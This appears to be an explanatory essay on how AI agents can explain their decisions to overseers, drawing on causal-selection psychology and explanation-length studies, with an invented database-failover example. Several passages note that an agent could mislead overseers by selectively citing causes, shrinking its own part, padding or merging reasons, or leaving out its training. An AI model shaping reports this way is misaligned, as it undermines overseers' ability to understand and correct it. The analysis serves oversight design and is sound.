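This helps an overseer with little time, since explanations can stay readable as the agent's plans become more complicated. But they also omit more reasons as the plans grow. Winikoff counted reasons without separating those that revealed another available option from those that restated a shared goal, so his results don't show how often the shorter explanations leave out an alternative. The results also cover only questions with a named foil. He tested separately whether people preferred the shorter explanations and trusted the agent more, but length alone can't show that an explanation kept the right reasons.

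### Agents without a tree

A BDI agent can produce these explanations because a programmer has already written down its options, their conditions and the points where it must choose. An agent built on a language model typically has instructions, a set of tools and a log of what it did. The log from the database failure would include the switch to the standby copy and the output of each command. It would not normally include the actions the model did not take, the conditions that ruled them out or any preference among the remaining actions. The model may write about some of this in its intermediate reasoning, but *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cautions that such text may or may not be what the model uses to reach its answer.

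Designers can add some of the missing structure around the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs onto the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires onto goals and constraints, and intentions onto active plans and tool calls. The language model can draft plans, but the surrounding software adopts and revises them according to explicit rules. This software could record a rejected plan and the rule that excluded it.

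Explicit structure can greatly improve a language model's explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 explained another agent's behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue task. When GPT-4 was given a decision path, which represents the agent's behaviour as a series of explicit decisions, 90 percent of its explanations of searching were correct. Without the path, none were, because GPT-4 assumed that the agent was carrying out a rescue. Newer models may guess better without a path, but they would still be guessing because they would have no record of the agent's decisions.

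Some researchers therefore have a formal system work out the reasons and use the language model only for conversation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) puts language-model agents between a user and an automated planner. The user asks questions in ordinary language, and the planner's own methods supply the explanation by identifying goals that conflict. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) answers contrastive questions about a robot directly from its behaviour tree, the branching structure of checks and actions that controls it. According to the paper, nothing guarantees that a language model's account of the robot would match the tree's reasoning. Both approaches require a planner or tree that makes the decisions, so they do not work for an agent whose language model chooses the actions.

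For those agents, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds explanations from the log. The software breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it infers from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating a requirement as met, and looks for evidence in the agent's notes and tool output. If the database agent was asked to reopen the shop without losing orders and announced success without checking the orders, the software would flag the mismatch. In tests on two benchmarks and three types of agent, human and automated judges rated these explanations as more complete and more faithful to the log than those from a language model asked to explain the log.

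This method compares what the agent did with the evidence for it, and the resulting report does not cover actions the agent did not take. *From Features to Actions* (2026) also works from logs, and identifies constraint violations such as misusing a tool or failing to recover from an error. Either method could show that the switch to the standby copy rested on an unchecked assumption, but neither would find D.

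*PolicyGuide* (2026) comes closer to recording alternatives. Its software has a language model track each user request through a workflow and fill in a structured record. One field holds the item the request concerns, such as a particular booking, and another lists every candidate the model examined and rejected, with the reason. An agent could use this record to explain why it changed one booking rather than another. However, the list covers only candidates the model examined, and the model writes the reasons itself.

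Another possibility is to build the missing structure from the agent's past behaviour. Winikoff suggests modelling observed behaviour as a policy graph, which records the situations an agent has been in and what it did in each, and then using the graph to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies such graphs to driving. In one scene, the car brakes, although according to the graph the best way to complete a lane change is to turn right while accelerating. The researchers query the graph about both actions, which is close to comparing a fact with a foil. But the foils come from what the agent has done before, so if an agent had never called the engineer, its graph would not include that action.

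Comparing a language-model agent's behaviour across occasions also requires matching actions by meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. A method that tracked only the option number would treat the cautious action and the reckless one as the same choice. The paper's method instead uses a description of what each action means, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

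The most direct proposal is to instruct a language model to compare the two options. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines language models that explain another agent's actions and sometimes rationalise bad ones. It suggests a prompt that forces the model to compare the chosen action with the next-best one and spell out the trade-off. The paper reports no test of this prompt, but recommends trying it on 20 cases in which the agent chose badly, and on correct choices to count false alarms.

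## Choosing which causes to cite

Comparing an action with a foil shortens the list of reasons for it but often leaves more than one. Winikoff's coffee agent had six reasons when the question named no foil, and still had two when it named a colleague's card. If the overseer has time for only one reason, the agent must choose among several true ones. Psychologists call this choice causal selection. Overseers bring their own habits of selection to the reports they read, so findings about how people select causes matter even for an agent that selects them differently.

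### Unusual events and broken rules

Hesslow ruled out oxygen as the explanation of the barn fire because other barns contain it too. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) attributes people's reluctance to blame oxygen for a fire to how normal oxygen is. If people regularly struck matches in a place where oxygen was rarely present, and fires started only when it was, oxygen should seem much more like a cause. Psychologists have known about this effect of frequency since at least Hilton and Slugoski (1986).

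Rules affect people's judgments in the same way. The standard example comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though in practice both do. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, although the assistant had done the same thing. In a later version by Phillips and colleagues, the rules allowed professors to take pens too, and participants were significantly less inclined to call the professor the cause.

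Both groups usually took pens in both versions, so frequency can't explain the difference. Icard and colleagues also describe a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which the assistants had permission but never took pens, while the professors had no permission and always did. This made the assistant's act the unusual one, but participants still tended to name the professor rather than the assistant as the cause.

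Cushman and colleagues found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what those who performed them had caused. Two overseers could likewise read the same log and name different causes if one thinks an agent should never change a database without permission and the other doesn't mind.

When one cause breaks a rule, people also see the other causes as less important, an effect called supersession. In a study by Kominsky and colleagues, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room at once, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy wasn't supposed to be there than when he was, although she did the same thing in both cases. An agent that mentions a human's mistake could therefore make its own part in a bad outcome seem smaller, even if everything it reports is true.

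The preference for abnormal causes can reverse when one cause is enough to produce the outcome. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, describe an experiment in which participants watched videos of two balls rolling towards a third. One ball had to pass a barrier that let balls through 80 percent of the time, and the other had to pass one that let them through 20 percent of the time. Both balls got through, and the third ball rolled through a gate. Participants mostly cited the ball that had been unlikely to get through when the third ball needed both hits to reach the gate, and the likely one when a single hit was enough.

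### Necessity and the degree of responsibility

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test produces strange results when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, the candidate would still have won without any one of the votes, so no vote counts as a cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by measuring how close each cause came to being decisive. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

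In a 6–5 result, each winning vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and each scores 1. In an 11–0 result, five of the other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 result, each scores 1/501. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that these numbers don't behave like probabilities. In the 6–5 election, for example, the scores of the six winning votes add up to 6.

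People's judgments partly follow this pattern. Lagnado and colleagues asked participants how responsible individual players were for their team's success or failure. The answers fitted a model that assigns players more responsibility if they were decisive or nearly so, and if they had seemed likely beforehand to be decisive. The measure is awkward for oversight because it can make each agent's responsibility small when many agents agree. If a company had eleven copies of an agent vote on each repair and all of them chose the standby copy, each would be only 1/6 responsible, and a report on any one of them could truthfully describe its part as small.

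Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of responsibility. They say that President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgment of him must also consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. Alternatives also matter to an overseer, because the database agent's decision to switch has a responsibility of 1 for the money spent whether or not a cheaper option existed.

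### Intention, knowledge and control

People also judge someone more harshly for deliberately doing something that person knew could end badly than for doing it in ignorance, according to *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), which summarises research on causal judgment.

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, separate from responsibility, which is roughly the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can also depend on what someone ought to have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for its side effects.

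Control also matters, because people often want an explanation to show them what they could change. Kirfel and colleagues illustrate this with the two balls. Suppose the third ball needs both hits, and ball A has a 20 percent chance of getting through and ball B an 80 percent chance. Ensuring that A gets through gives an 80 percent chance of success, and blocking it gives none, a difference of 0.8. Doing the same for B makes a difference of only 0.2. If one hit is enough, the figures swap, and B is the better ball to control. In both cases, people tend to cite the cause that would be most useful to change.

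### Two formal accounts of why norms matter

One early formal account ranks causes by how normal the world would have been without them. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) applies it to the pen example. To test the professor as a cause, one imagines that only the assistant took a pen. To test the assistant, one imagines that only the professor did, which still breaks the rule. The first world is more normal, so the professor is the better cause.

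Icard and colleagues developed a numerical measure of causal strength. It depends on *p*, how readily people imagine the cause happening, which is high for common or permitted events and low for rare or forbidden ones:

strength = (1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the cause, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome in a situation where neither was present.

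Suppose that *p* is 0.8 for taking a pen with permission and 0.2 for taking one without. If the professor has no permission and it took both people to empty the desk, the professor's necessity is 1. The sufficiency is 0.8, the chance that the assistant takes the other pen. The professor's strength is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the same calculation gives the assistant 0.36. The formula gives these scores for three versions of the story:

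| | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both have permission, and both pens matter | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Only the assistant has permission, and both pens matter | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Only the assistant has permission, and either would have emptied the desk | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The professor's score rises from the first row to the second, while the assistant's falls sharply, which is supersession. In the third row the order reverses, as it did with the balls when one hit was enough. Icard and colleagues predicted that abnormal causes would sometimes seem weaker, and confirmed this in two experiments. The formula also implies that breaking a rule adds more to a cause's strength when the other cause breaks one too. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports such an interaction in a study of moral norms with 1,000 participants and a study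 of norms of proper functioning with 3,000.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, start from the different idea that people look for robust causes. A robust cause would have led to the same outcome even if the circumstances had differed somewhat. Oxygen is not a robust cause of a fire, but people can notice this only by imagining situations without the match or lightning that started it.

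In Quillien and Lucas's model, people imagine many versions of what happened and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those versions. Each imagined event keeps its actual outcome with probability *s*, and otherwise follows its usual odds. Suppose a player draws a green ball that had a 10 percent chance of coming up. If *s* is 0.5, the green ball comes up in 55 percent of the imagined draws. In their experiments, the best-fitting value of *s* was 0.73, so the imagined versions stayed fairly close to what happened.

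The two accounts make different predictions about one of the games. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins by drawing at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. Participants saw someone draw four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. The formula from Icard and colleagues predicts that people will credit the likely draws, but the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, as the correlation model predicts (6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale).

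People don't always favour the most or least likely cause, either. In a larger experiment, a player drew from three urns, in which 5, 50 and 95 percent of the balls were coloured, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, participants gave the 50 percent urn the most credit. When only the 95 percent draw failed, they gave the 5 percent urn more credit than the 50 percent urn. In the model, this change occurs because imagined games are biased towards what actually happened. The likely draw therefore fails in many of them, and the player needs the unlikely draw to win.

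To select causes as people do, an agent would therefore need to know how the causes combine and how likely each was, as well as which were unusual. Even then, its imitation might fail outside simple games in which people know the rules and the odds. Overseers usually have to work out what happened as well as explain it. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 participants had to do both, and their preferences departed from the predictions in important ways. It is also unsettled which mental process people use to select a cause. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a more realistic situation and found that a new model with a different account of that process performed as well as the leading ones.

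### What readers infer from the cited cause

People select causes in regular ways, so listeners can learn more from an explanation than it states. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who must pass tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that Suzy is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" The flatmate will probably conclude that anatomy was Suzy's weak subject.

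They tested this with the balls and with an animated version of the motion-detector story. Participants first chose explanations themselves and then read one chosen by a fictional participant called Ben. In the first experiment, 154 people knew whether the outcome had needed both causes, but not which cause was abnormal. They guessed which one Ben had cited, on a scale from 0 (certain it was the normal cause) to 100 (certain it was the abnormal cause). The average was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

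The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew whether Ben had cited the normal or the abnormal cause, and guessed whether the outcome had needed both. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that it had, they averaged 74 when he cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one. In their own explanations, participants cited the abnormal cause 87 percent of the time when both were necessary and 33 percent when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, hearing the abnormal cause cited should raise the probability that both were necessary to 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33), or about 73 percent, which is close to the participants' average of 74. The results may overstate how well people generally make this inference, because Kirfel and colleagues excluded more than a quarter of recruits in each experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention.

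*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) derives the effects of norms on causal judgment from a formal theory of conversation. But communication alone can't explain why people prefer the causes they do. Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could draw the same inferences if everyone's preferences were reversed, as long as they shared the speaker's rule.

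People usually explain an event by citing its abnormal cause, but an AI agent may use a different rule. If it cites whichever cause came first in its log, an overseer who assumes the usual human rule will conclude that this cause was the abnormal one. That conclusion may be wrong even though the report is true and the agent did not intend to mislead anyone. Telling overseers which rule the agent uses would help. The rule is partly a matter of convention, so it could differ from the one people use among themselves.

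### Five reasons for switching to the standby copy

In the database example, suppose the overseer asks why the agent switched to the standby copy rather than pausing orders and asking the engineer, which was cheaper. The case needs a few more invented details:

- A sale had tripled the usual number of orders.
- A technician had forgotten to turn on a setting that makes the agent get a human's approval before it changes databases. Company procedure requires this setting.
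- The shop's manager had told the agent that afternoon to put staying open ahead of small savings, knowing that it would then be less likely to call anyone.
- Two standby copies were up to date, and either would have done.
- The agent had learned in training to finish tasks without help.

Suppose the agent would have called the engineer if any of these had been different, except that one standby copy would have been enough. Each criterion then leads to a different answer.

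| Criterion | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | The sale |
| Broken rule | The missing approval setting |
| Deliberate act with known consequences | The manager's instruction |
| Necessity | A tie between the sale, the setting, the instruction and the training |
| Robustness | Depends on which alternatives one imagines |

The degree of responsibility doesn't break the tie, because the four necessary causes each score 1. Each standby copy scores 1/2, because the switch would depend on it only if the other copy were unavailable.

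How robust a cause the training is depends on which cases the overseer imagines. If the overseer imagines other nights with the same agent, the training never varies, so Quillien and Lucas's measure assigns it zero strength. If the overseer imagines other agents on the same night, the training separates those that would have called the engineer from those that wouldn't, and it correlates perfectly with the switch. The first comparison is useful to someone who runs the shop, and the second to someone deciding whether to keep the agent.

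### Whose norms the agent should use

Whether the sale counts as unusual depends on the reader. An overseer who helped plan it would consider it normal, while one from the database team might not have heard of it. To cite what its overseer would find abnormal, an agent therefore needs a model of what that overseer considers normal. If it uses its own experience instead, it may omit whatever it does every day. For example, working alone is statistically normal for an agent that has handled hundreds of faults that way, so it may not mention having done so, even though this might surprise the overseer more than anything else in the log.

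The choice of norms also gives the agent a lot of power over the explanation. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) acknowledges that whoever ranks situations by normality can make any causal claim come out false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. An agent could exclude its training from the causes, for example, by treating different training as too far-fetched to consider. According to the paper, evidence from psychology and law may limit this freedom but probably won't always settle on one correct ranking.

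A company can limit it further by writing the norms down before anything goes wrong. The norms have to be specific because, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, people must be able to tell whether someone broke a norm before they judge what caused the outcome. They can do this with a policy on who may take pens, but not with "don't cause problems", because they would first have to decide who caused the problem. Similarly, the agent can use "get approval before changing databases" to choose which causes to cite, but not "act in the shop's interest".

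### Correcting faults and assigning blame

The best argument for selecting causes by norms is that it directs the overseer's attention to something they can correct. In the database example, citing the broken rule points the overseer to the approval setting. Turning it on takes a moment, and would have led the agent to call the engineer that night. A report that cited the standby copies would be just as true, but nobody would want to fix the problem by letting the copies go out of date. Kirfel and colleagues add that working out the best thing to change can be too complex for the listener, so it helps if the speaker has already done it. This would be especially useful to an overseer with little time.

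However, psychologists disagree about whether people select causes for this purpose. Some think people cite the rule-breaker because they want to blame someone, or because they take "what caused it?" to mean "who is accountable?" Kirfel and colleagues doubt that blame explains the whole pattern, since people don't blame a billiard ball for getting past a barrier. But the two motives are hard to separate when the rule-breaker is a person. A report that names the technician could lead the company to discipline them, and supersession would make the manager's instruction and the agent's training seem less important than they were.

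Omitting the training is more serious. It is present every night and breaks no written rule, so choosing causes by norms will rarely pick it out, just as people don't mention oxygen when they explain a fire. Turning on the approval setting would prevent another unapproved switch, but the agent would still avoid asking for help wherever approval isn't compulsory. An overseer might correct the settings cited in a hundred such reports without learning that the same tendency contributed to all of the incidents.

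One remedy is for every report to name the agent's objective alongside the abnormal cause, which makes the explanation slightly longer. Another is to let overseers decide which kinds of reason are relevant, but an overseer who has never thought about the agent's training is unlikely to ask about it. Naming the objective also works only if the agent can describe it accurately. In the example, the agent could truthfully report that the manager had told it to keep the shop open, and the overseer might mistake that instruction for the agent's whole objective.

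## How short the explanation should be

Naming the agent's objective as well as the abnormal cause adds one sentence to a report. The agent could also add the other necessary causes, how each one worked and how sure it is of them, all of which might be true and relevant. But the overseer has little time, and Miller's survey reported that people find explanations with fewer causes more believable. That preference is a reason to write short reports only if it usually leads people to the right explanation. Otherwise, it is a reason to be wary of them.

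### The preference for fewer causes

In 1993 the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall asked people to judge two explanations for why a woman called Cheryl had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach: either she was pregnant, or she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants rated pregnancy as both the better explanation and the more probable one. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that this doesn't show a preference for simplicity. Participants may have preferred pregnancy just because they thought it was more probable than three separate things being true at once.

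Lombrozo invented diseases and set their frequencies herself to separate simplicity from probability. Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg treating a patient with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two others always caused one symptom each, so a patient with both of those diseases would have the same symptoms. When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

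Another 144 people read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50, while the other two varied from rare to so common that having both was ten times as likely as having the single one. In a further experiment, 108 people watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading numbers. The table gives the percentage who chose the single disease in the versions that both experiments used.

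| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Read the numbers | Watched the slides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

People responded to the frequencies, but they started with a strong lean towards a single cause. Among those who read the numbers, the pair of diseases had to be about four times as probable as the single disease before the group would split evenly. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6, and the ratio was closer to two among those who watched slides. Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the lean, because the 69 percent of number readers who could solve a problem that required combining two probabilities were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

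Suppose a patient has two symptoms, and one disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 explains both. Two other diseases explain one symptom each, and each affects 1 person in 20. If these two are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, then 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 person in 400, has both. Assuming that all three diseases always produce their symptoms, the pair is 1,000/400, or 2.5, times as probable as the single disease. A doctor choosing between the two explanations should therefore give the pair a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71 percent. Someone with the fourfold lean toward a single cause would treat the single disease as if it affected 4 people in 1,000, compare that with 2.5 in 1,000 for the pair, and choose the single disease, which would be wrong in about 71 percent of such cases.

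People's preference for the single disease shrinks when they are told how often the pair occurs instead of having to calculate it. In a version where the pair was 1.5 times as probable as the single disease, 61 percent of those who had to combine the frequencies themselves chose the single disease. In her last experiment, Lombrozo also told people that about 73 aliens had both of the more common diseases, and only 17 percent chose the single disease. Asking a separate group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had much less effect, with 46 percent still choosing the single disease.

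People may also be responding to how easy an explanation is to take in, and only indirectly to how many causes it has. According to *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, the bias toward simpler explanations disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, or after people had seen several similar cases, although the number of causes stayed the same. If that holds up, a clearly written report with two causes need not be less believable than one with a single cause, but an agent could also make a poor explanation more convincing by writing it well.

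### When people want more causes

Outside the laboratory, people often want fuller explanations. Someone who asks why a country's population keeps growing probably expects several reasons, and readers tend to rate answers to everyday questions like this higher when they include more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer propose in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. On that view, "the disk was full" would satisfy an overseer who asked why one query was slow, but not one who asked why the whole shop went down during a sale.

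In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue that people use two opposing rules of thumb. People take fewer causes as a sign that an explanation was probable before the evidence came in, and more causes as a sign that it fits the evidence. Prior probability and fit both matter, because the odds between two explanations are their prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose an aircraft crashes, and either the landing system failed or the wings and engine both did. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the single failure is initially 1,000 times as probable as the double failure. But if witnesses saw black smoke from the engine, and a crash with smoke is 10,000 times as probable after the double failure, then the double failure becomes 10 times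 as probable as the single one.

They tested the idea with imaginary creatures, using a scale from −5 (the simple explanation) to 5 (the complex one). Participants averaged −2.19 when asked whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or two. They averaged 1.41 when asked whether an elf with one disease or an elf with two was more likely to develop both symptoms, so they thought two diseases fitted the evidence better. In later experiments, people favoured one cause less strongly when causes only sometimes produced their effects, and less strongly for social events than for physical ones, though they still favoured it overall, even for social events.

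An agent's decisions involve instructions, colleagues and company rules as well as machinery, so these results suggest that an overseer might accept a longer explanation of a decision than of a hardware fault. The two rules of thumb are less certain. The supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* report that people in a very similar study thought the simpler explanation fitted the evidence better, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity* disputes the other rule, because its participants made arithmetic mistakes that led them to overestimate the complex explanation's prior probability.

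Other studies have tested when people prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements of causes with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed in the third arrangement. In five experiments, Zemla et al. (2023) found that the preference weakens when an explanation also describes the mechanism by which each cause produces its effect. An explanation with more causes has more mechanisms to describe, so it gives a fuller picture.

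Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the tasks people were given. *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that studies in which people prefer complex explanations typically use different tasks and materials from studies in which they prefer simple ones. In the Zorg task, the explanations were rivals, and an extra disease was another claim that might be false. Someone reading an everyday answer usually takes the causes as given and judges whether they are enough to explain the event, so an extra cause helps.

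A decision report can contain both kinds of explanation, but the case for simplicity applies only to the agent's diagnosis of what broke. The diagnosis is one of several competing guesses, and each additional fault makes it less probable unless the evidence requires it. The reasons for the agent's own choice don't compete with each other. In the previous example, the sale, the missing approval setting, the manager's instruction and the agent's training all contributed to the switch, and leaving out three of them would shorten the report without making it more accurate.

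### Soundness and completeness

Shortening an explanation can make it less sound or less complete. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that each part describes the system truthfully, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. A report that gives only one of four real reasons is sound but incomplete, while one that replaces a complicated reason with a simple, roughly correct one is less sound.

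They built a program that recommended songs. It found listeners with similar tastes, collected the artists they played, and then had 100 decision trees vote on each song. A decision tree is a series of tests, here on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations each, with printed sheets explaining the program's choices. After every song, a researcher asked the participants why they thought the program had picked it.

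The most sound sheets described the program's real trees, the moderately sound ones described a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound ones described a single test on one feature. The researchers varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and by including or omitting the program's confidence and an overview of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

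| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the top four scores | Most participants trusted the sheets highly |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Participants saw little benefit for the effort |
| High | Low | Among the worst | More trust, but high perceived effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Best perceived value for the effort, least trust |

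The fullest version did best, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to overwhelm people and the medium one to be the best compromise. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, and detail about the trees could even hinder people. Those with the most sound sheets expressed uncertainty or asked for more information 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. At the other extreme, a participant with the one-feature sheets could not see why the program kept citing loudness.

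Each version had only four or five participants, so the study is weak evidence about which version is best. Sessions lasted up to two hours, whereas an overseer with a failing database has only minutes. Nothing important depended on the songs, and nobody measured whether participants got better at rejecting bad recommendations. The study is still useful as an early warning to designers that shortening an explanation does not necessarily make it easier to understand.

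Later experiments, which measured decisions, suggest that what the extra material covers matters more than its amount. In Benk and Miller's experiment, adding an explanation to a recommendation made people even more willing to accept it. But in Le and colleagues' study, evidence on all three prices made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction.

### What an overseer loses when a report is short

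Most obviously, a shorter explanation leaves out causes. Comparing the choice with a foil has already removed the reasons the two options share, so any further cut removes something that made a difference. If the database agent has room for one reason and cites the missing approval setting, the overseer won't hear about the manager's instruction or the training. The overseer is also unlikely to infer them. Neuroscience News, reporting on research into simple explanations, describes people's tendency to focus on causes that are present and overlook relevant factors they can't immediately observe.

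A short report also tends to omit the agent's uncertainty, which can change which option is best. Suppose the database had two symptoms, slow queries and dropped connections, with the same odds as the two diseases. One rare fault could cause both, or two common faults could cause one each. The agent correctly judges the two common faults more probable, so it reports two faults and proposes switching to the standby copy. The rare fault still has a 29 percent chance of being the cause. Suppose it would also ruin the standby copy, and the company would then have to restore the backup for another 400 thousand dollars. The expected cost of switching is then 30 + 0.29 × 400, or about 146 thousand dollars, while repairing the database in place costs 60 thousand whichever diagnosis is right. A report that gave only the most probable diagnosis would therefore lead the overseer to approve the wrong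 plan.

A short explanation can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. After choosing an explanation, the people who had watched Lombrozo's slides estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as probable as the single disease, those who still chose the single disease estimated on average that 19 percent of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent, and the true figure was about 7. The overestimates appeared only where the single disease was an improbable explanation, so Lombrozo concluded that people's choices had probably distorted their estimates, not the other way round. An overseer who accepts "the disk was full" might likewise overestimate how often disks fill up, and question the next such report less.

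Longer reports don't automatically fix this, since people also tend to rate everyday explanations higher when they contain more causes. An agent that wanted approval could add causes to pad a weak case as easily as it could leave out awkward details. Overseers would do better to specify what a report must contain than how long it should be.

### Budgets, uncertainty and layers

One such rule is a fixed limit, for example three reasons and 100 words. The overseer then knows how long a report will take to read, and the agent can't bury an important reason on the fourth page. But a limit that is generous for a routine restart would be too tight for a failure with four necessary causes. An agent could also get around a limit on reasons by combining the sale and the manager's instruction into a single reason, "business pressure". A company could set higher limits in advance for riskier decisions,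 and require the agent to state how many reasons it left out.

Stating the number omitted takes only a few words, and readers need it. Every participant in the song study assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything the program used. People evidently find it hard to tell from an explanation alone whether it is complete.

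A compulsory line on uncertainty would address the problem of the rare fault, but only if it gives the right information. In the song study, only two people mentioned the program's confidence, once each. Lombrozo's participants, however, changed their choices dramatically when they learned how many aliens had both diseases. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes a similar pattern in experiments with 2,820 people, who preferred simple causes when given no statistics but often lost or reversed that preference when given them.

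The numbers probably had different effects because a count of aliens with both diseases is evidence about which of two explanations is right, whereas "93 percent confident that you'll like this song" gives the listener no alternative to consider. An agent should therefore do the multiplication itself and name the strongest rival explanation: "There is a 29 percent chance that a single fault caused both problems, in which case the standby copy will fail too." This statement is only as accurate as the agent's estimate, so someone also has to check over many reports whether the events it calls 29 percent likely happen about 29 percent of the time.

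The most popular compromise is a layered report, which gives a short answer first and lets the overseer expand it for more detail. Kulesza and colleagues suggested something like this for their program, with a concrete explanation of each song on top and the general overview available on demand. Their own results show a risk that people will seldom open the second layer. Participants consulted the sheet about the particular song almost every time but rarely consulted the overview, although half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. People with the most detailed song sheets looked at the overview about half as often as people with the simplest ones. Participants may have paid less attention to the overview because it never changed. If so, an agent could mark any layer whose contents differ from the usual.

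In Kornowicz's experiment on evaluative AI, more than a third of the participants who had to click to see the evidence skipped it at least once, which points to the same risk. Overseers may be more diligent because they can act on what they read. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and others in which people with no direct control over a program's reasoning had very little interest in any explanation. But even if overseers skipped the lower layers half as often as Kornowicz's participants skipped the evidence, some decisions would still rest on the top layer alone.

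Anything that could change the decision should therefore go in the top layer, including the strongest rival diagnosis and the comparison with asking a human. The logs and detailed mechanisms can go in lower layers, where an auditor with more time can find them. The order matters even for overseers who read everything. Tullio and colleagues studied a program that predicted whether office workers were available. Users who saw evidence against their idea of how the program worked often tried to fit the evidence to that idea. Overseers who first see a warning in the third layer might likewise fit it to the view they formed from the first.

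## Saying what would have changed the decision

A layered report can put the agent's main reasons at the top, but the overseer still has to trust that those were the reasons. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, which the overseer can test. For example, "I switched to the standby copy because the shop was busy" is hard to check, but the agent could add, "If fewer than 200 orders an hour had been coming in, I would have called the engineer." Anyone who can rerun the agent with 199 orders an hour can then see whether it calls the engineer.

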